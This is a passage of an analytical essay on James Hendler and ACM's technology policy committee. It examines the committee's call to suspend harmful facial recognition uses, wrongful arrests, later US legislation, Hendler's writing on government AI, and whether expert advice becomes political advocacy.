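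Known wrongful arrests have continued. The Federation counted at least nine in the US as of March 2026, while Biometric Update described a Florida case in June as the fifteenth. The lists may use different criteria, and neither total can be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police run or how many mistakes go undiscovered. Most, but not all, of the people arrested were Black. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. She appears to be the white grandmother who, according to the Federation, spent nearly six months in jail over a fraud in a state she had never visited.

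Many of these cases involved bad police work as well as bad matches. In one, police arrested Christopher Gatlin after a facial recognition search using a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face, and steered the victim towards identifying him. He spent 17 months in jail. Better training might have prevented that, as the 2019 signers would presumably argue. But New York's police already had detailed rules, including one that a match is only a lead, when they arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had first described.

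### US law since 2020

Congress has not passed the moratorium bill. Its sponsors reintroduced it in June 2021 after it failed in the previous session, according to Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*. Five Democrats introduced it again in September 2026. The latest version would bar federal agencies from identifying people by their faces, voices or gait until Congress passed another law allowing it, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). Under the bill, courts could not admit evidence that agencies gathered in violation of it, and people whose data the government had misused could sue.

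Immigration enforcement has made the issue more urgent. Federal agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to scan the faces of people they encounter and check them against several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, an opinion piece (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), described its use during a large operation in Minnesota earlier in the year. This is a clear example of what the committee wanted to suspend, since a false match could lead to someone's detention or deportation. A narrower bill, announced in *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026), would stop the two main immigration enforcement agencies from using facial recognition and require the deletion of data already collected.

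Lawmakers who want broad limits on facial recognition have to decide how to treat harmless uses. The Congressional Research Service warned that a loose definition of the technology could accidentally restrict uses such as unlocking a personal phone. The committee avoided this problem by calling for a suspension only of harmful uses, but its wording would be difficult to enforce as law without a list of prohibited uses or someone to decide which uses qualify.

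States and cities have adopted their own rules. Maryland allows police to use facial recognition only for certain serious crimes and requires notice to the defense. Montana and Utah require a warrant. Detroit police cannot put someone in a lineup based only on a facial recognition match. San Francisco and Boston ban police use.

The committee's call also covered the private sector, which has faced some limits too. Portland bans private use in public places, and federal regulators barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Maung (2026) reported in *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition* that the county, which includes Buffalo, passed one of the country's strictest laws on business use on May 26, 2026.

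There is no evidence that USTPC's call led to any of these measures, and no public withdrawal of the call has come to light. Hendler's conditions have been only partly met. NIST now publishes regular results by demographic group, but companies can choose not to take part, and there is still no comprehensive federal law. In November 2026, the sponsors of a New Jersey bill said they wanted to find out how police were using facial recognition before deciding how to restrict it, according to *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026).

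## What did Hendler think computing professionals owe policymakers?

Hendler thought computing professionals owed policymakers a clear account of how technology works, and owed the public some effort to make sure people use it responsibly. He said so most directly in July 2021, in comments Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute published when he moved from chairing USTPC to chairing ACM's Technology Policy Council. "Policy is often made by people who don't understand the technology," he said, and the council's mission was to give policymakers the technical background to make better decisions. He also called it "vitally important that technologists ensure our inventions can be used responsibly".

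The duty to provide background can conflict with the duty to ensure responsible use. An adviser can explain how a face-matching system makes mistakes and leave the decision to Congress, but ensuring responsible use sometimes means recommending a decision, as USTPC did when it called for a suspension of harmful uses of facial recognition.

Neither idea was new to the committee. A column in Communications of the ACM, from when the committee was still called USACM, made the same complaint about policymakers and described helping the public understand and benefit from computing as a "professional duty" of ACM members. Princeton CITP's *Tech Policy* (2024), a more recent conference report, supports the complaint, listing gaps in the government's technical expertise among the main obstacles to good policy. It also lists gridlock in Congress and the difficulty of international cooperation, which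 better technical briefings would not fix.

Hendler's 2021 comments on social media suggest how he divided the work between experts and everyone else. Facebook's Oversight Board had just upheld the company's ban on Donald Trump for the time being, and Hendler pointed out that no clear legal framework existed for judging such a ban. According to ExpertFile's *James Hendler*, he wanted rules that society had agreed on, like those for libel, that would define harmful misinformation and make someone responsible for it. Technologists would "help inform this debate". They could warn, for example, that AI could not identify harmful misinformation without a definition, because computers are "very bad at 'I'll know it when I see it'".

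### His 2019 essay on government use of AI

Hendler gave his personal view of AI in government in an April 2019 essay for The Conversation, *As governments adopt artificial intelligence there's little oversight and lots of danger*. He chaired USTPC at the time, but he wrote as a longtime AI researcher who had worked on many government projects, and he did not mention his ACM post.

Federal and state agencies were looking for ways to use AI, partly because of a new executive order from President Trump. Hendler thought AI could make government more effective and gave the example of Emma, a chatbot that the Department of Homeland Security developed in 2015. Emma could answer questions from people who didn't know the official terms. By late 2016 it was handling nearly half a million questions a month, which gave staff more time for complicated ones.

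Flint, Michigan, had to replace its lead water pipes, but its records were incomplete and digging up every pipe would have been extremely expensive. Computer scientists and government staff used data on 55,000 properties, such as the age of each home, to estimate which ones had lead pipes. Hendler reported that when inspectors checked, the algorithm was right 70% of the time. Some residents objected that it unfairly left out their homes, and the city stopped using it. After that, only 15% of the pipes that crews dug up were lead.

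These figures make a weaker case than Hendler suggested. He also wrote that 80% of the pipes dug up before the city used the algorithm had needed replacing, more than the algorithm's 70%. The later drop to 15% is striking, but it may be partly because crews had already replaced pipes at the addresses most likely to need it.

Hendler's main example of a bad use was a DHS proposal to have software predict which asylum seekers would contribute to society and which might be terrorists. In 2017 he and more than four dozen other AI researchers wrote to the acting secretary to object. They argued that software could not measure such traits reliably or objectively.

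One of their reasons was "data skew", meaning that a system's ability to predict a trait depends partly on how common the trait is in its training data. A database of 300 million people contains 3 million examples of a trait shared by one person in 100, but only 300 examples of a trait shared by one in a million. Terrorism is extremely rare, so a system would have few examples of it to learn from.

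Even with more training data, a small error rate would produce many errors, as it does when police search a large database of faces. If one applicant in a million were a terrorist and the software wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, it would flag about 10,000 innocent people for every terrorist it could catch.

In May 2018 DHS announced that it would not use machine learning in this way. Hendler wrote that the researchers' arguments had "proved convincing", although the only evidence he gave was the decision itself.

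He had similar worries about software that helps predict crime, set bail, decide sentences or hire government workers, because technical problems and limited data can bias the results by race, gender or cultural background. With no government-wide oversight of AI in the US, he thought the best way to avoid abuses was to teach the public about appropriate uses through conversation between scientists, concerned citizens and public administrators, who would also help decide when and where AI was inappropriate.

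Conversation is a modest remedy for the dangers Hendler described, since it can't stop an agency from buying a bad system. In the asylum case, by his account, experts had taken their objections directly to the head of a department. A year after the essay, the committee he chaired asked for much more, including full legal accountability for harm.

The essay also relies on the idea that better understanding leads to more trust. Hendler accepted that people sometimes have good reason to distrust AI, but he thought the problem in Flint was that residents did not understand that the city was using it well and checking its results. Some residents may have understood this and still reasonably wanted the city to check their pipes, because a family whose home the algorithm passed over would bear the risk if the estimate was wrong.

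The Technology Policy Council has since published TechBriefs that challenge his explanation. According to ACM, one rejects the common belief that people distrust data systems because they know too little about data, since greater knowledge often makes them more distrustful. ACM says another, from January 2024, adds that public distrust can reveal harms that developers and regulators miss. *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on computer science and law, gives Hendler some support. It treats poor understanding of AI as one source of distrust, alongside faulty data, misuse and frequent errors.

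### What "nonpartisan" covers

Advisers can be neutral by favoring no political party, favoring no commercial interest, or recommending no policy. ACM has used all three ideas to describe its policy work, but it has not applied all of them to USTPC.

In Hendler's time, ACM called the committee's work "entirely non-partisan and apolitical". The claim to favor no party is plausible, since the partners ACM listed for the committee in August 2021 included both Common Cause, which campaigns for voting rights, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. "Apolitical" is harder to defend, because the committee took a side in a political dispute when it called for a suspension of facial recognition. Democrats in Congress had already introduced a bill to halt federal use of the technology.

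The claim about commercial interests is older. ACM said that USACM had to be a "non-partisan, honest broker" of expertise, free from the influence of vested interests, because its members came from so many backgrounds. Setting that standard doesn't prove that USACM met it. Some members worked in industry, and academics have interests too. In its *Van Buren* brief, for example, USTPC defended the kind of automated data collection that computer scientists use in their own research. The committee had an interest in the case, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

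USTPC has never ruled out recommending policy. USACM's web page was headed "Advocating and Educating on Behalf of the Computing Community". Global Security Mag (2018) reported that in April 2018, shortly before Hendler took over, USACM urged Congress to reconsider whether existing definitions of consent, enforcement powers and penalties were enough to protect people's privacy. ACM's 2025 procedures still allow the committee to take positions.

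TechBriefs come closest to avoiding recommendations. Their "primary goal is to inform rather than advocate for specific policies". ACM was already using that wording in November 2021, when Hendler chaired the council that publishes them. Some fit the description fairly well, such as the one on automated vehicles, which warns regulators not to assume that driverless cars will reduce deaths and injuries. Others recommend policies. The first TechBrief, on computing and climate change, came out while Hendler chaired the council and called for clear, enforceable laws to cut the industry's carbon emissions. A later one, on generative AI, called for regulation at every stage from design to deployment.

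The words "primary" and "specific" allow this, since a TechBrief can say a law is necessary without saying what should be in it. But policymakers who expect only technical background will often get a recommendation too.

A society that takes positions also has to consider members who disagree. *ACL Policy on Political Statements and Actions* notes that researchers join the Association for Computational Linguistics "without an expectation that their membership implies engagement in political activities". ACM addresses this with a rule that USTPC does not necessarily speak for the whole association. Hendler did not always keep to that distinction. Explaining the case against online voting, he said that "the ACM has worked hard as an organization" to set out its reasoning, according to ExpertFile, although the letter to state officials came from USTPC and its partners.

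### When technical advice becomes advocacy

The strongest objection to the committee's use of its expertise is that computer scientists have no special authority to decide which risks a society should accept. Researchers can measure the bias in facial recognition, and court and employment records can show how false matches have harmed people. But these findings justify suspending the technology only if its mistakes do more harm than the suspension would. Judging that requires weighing, for example, an innocent person's months in jail against a violent crime that police fail to solve. The police groups that opposed a ban in 2019 could have accepted every error rate that NIST published and still rejected the case for a suspension.

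In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished an "honest broker", who sets out a range of policy options, from an "issue advocate", who argues for a particular one. By those definitions, USTPC's 2020 call was advocacy, even though ACM had described the committee's predecessor as an honest broker. Pielke did not think open advocacy was improper, but he was more worried about experts who present a political choice as if the science had settled it.

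Technical advice is also difficult to separate entirely from value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists must decide when they have enough evidence to accept a claim, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence that a drug contains no poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Hendler's comparison of phone locks with police systems rests on similar reasoning. Anyone who says a system is accurate enough for police work has made a judgment about harm. But Rudner's argument doesn't show that computer scientists judge harm better than anyone else.

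The committee has a better defense when the law has already set the standard, because experts can then say whether a system meets it without choosing the standard themselves. If a law forbids employers to discriminate by race, a computer scientist can test whether a face-scanning lock shuts out Black employees more often than white ones, and a lawyer can advise on whether that breaks the law. ACM said the committee drew on lawyers and public policy professionals as well as computer scientists when it wrote its facial recognition statement. The call itself covered only uses that threatened "established" rights.

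Similarly, in the asylum letter, the researchers told DHS that no software could reliably measure what the department had chosen to measure. They did not need to settle how many refugees the country should admit to say this.

But this defense covers only part of the 2020 call. AIhub reported the committee's complaint that the necessary regulation was missing. The committee did not point to a general legal limit on false matches, or on differences between groups, that these systems had failed to meet. It therefore had to judge for itself how much error was too much and who should bear the risk while lawmakers decided. It was entitled to make and publish that judgment, but the judgment was political as well as technical.

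There is no known direct reply from Hendler to this objection, but his 2019 essay suggests one. He wanted scientists to work out the limits on AI together with citizens and officials. By that reasoning, a suspension would give people time to have the discussion before the technology became too common to remove. The suspension would still have drawbacks in the meantime, and the people affected might not agree that the discussion was worth the wait.

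### Later statements

Hendler returned to facial recognition in February 2022, when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was planning to require online tax filers to create an account with ID.me, a private company that compares a selfie with a person's identity documents. In *Facial Recognition Plan from IRS Raises Big Concerns*, which Scientific American reprinted from The Conversation, Hendler mentioned that he chaired ACM's global council but presented the conclusions as his own.

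Some of his concerns were technical. Illness, aging or an accident can change a face, and he asked readers to imagine being locked out of their medical insurance account because of an injury. He also wanted to know who checked the company's security. Beyond these technical problems, he worried that government agencies could use private companies to get around rules that limit how they track people, or to create something like the national identity card that privacy advocates on the left and right had long opposed.

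Hendler wrote that the risks did not mean "facial recognition technology shouldn't be used at all", but asked the government to take much more care before going ahead. This was milder than the committee's 2020 recommendation, even though he was now relying more openly on political arguments.

He has also continued to discuss technology with the public. Since 2018 he has been a panelist on a public radio program about current political issues, according to Nemertes' *James Hendler*. In February 2026 he was the guest on WAMC's call-in program about AI, *Artificial Intelligence with Jim Hendler 2/24/26* (2026). WAMC's written notes for the program describe his career but not his answers, so it is unclear whether he has changed his mind about what experts owe policymakers.
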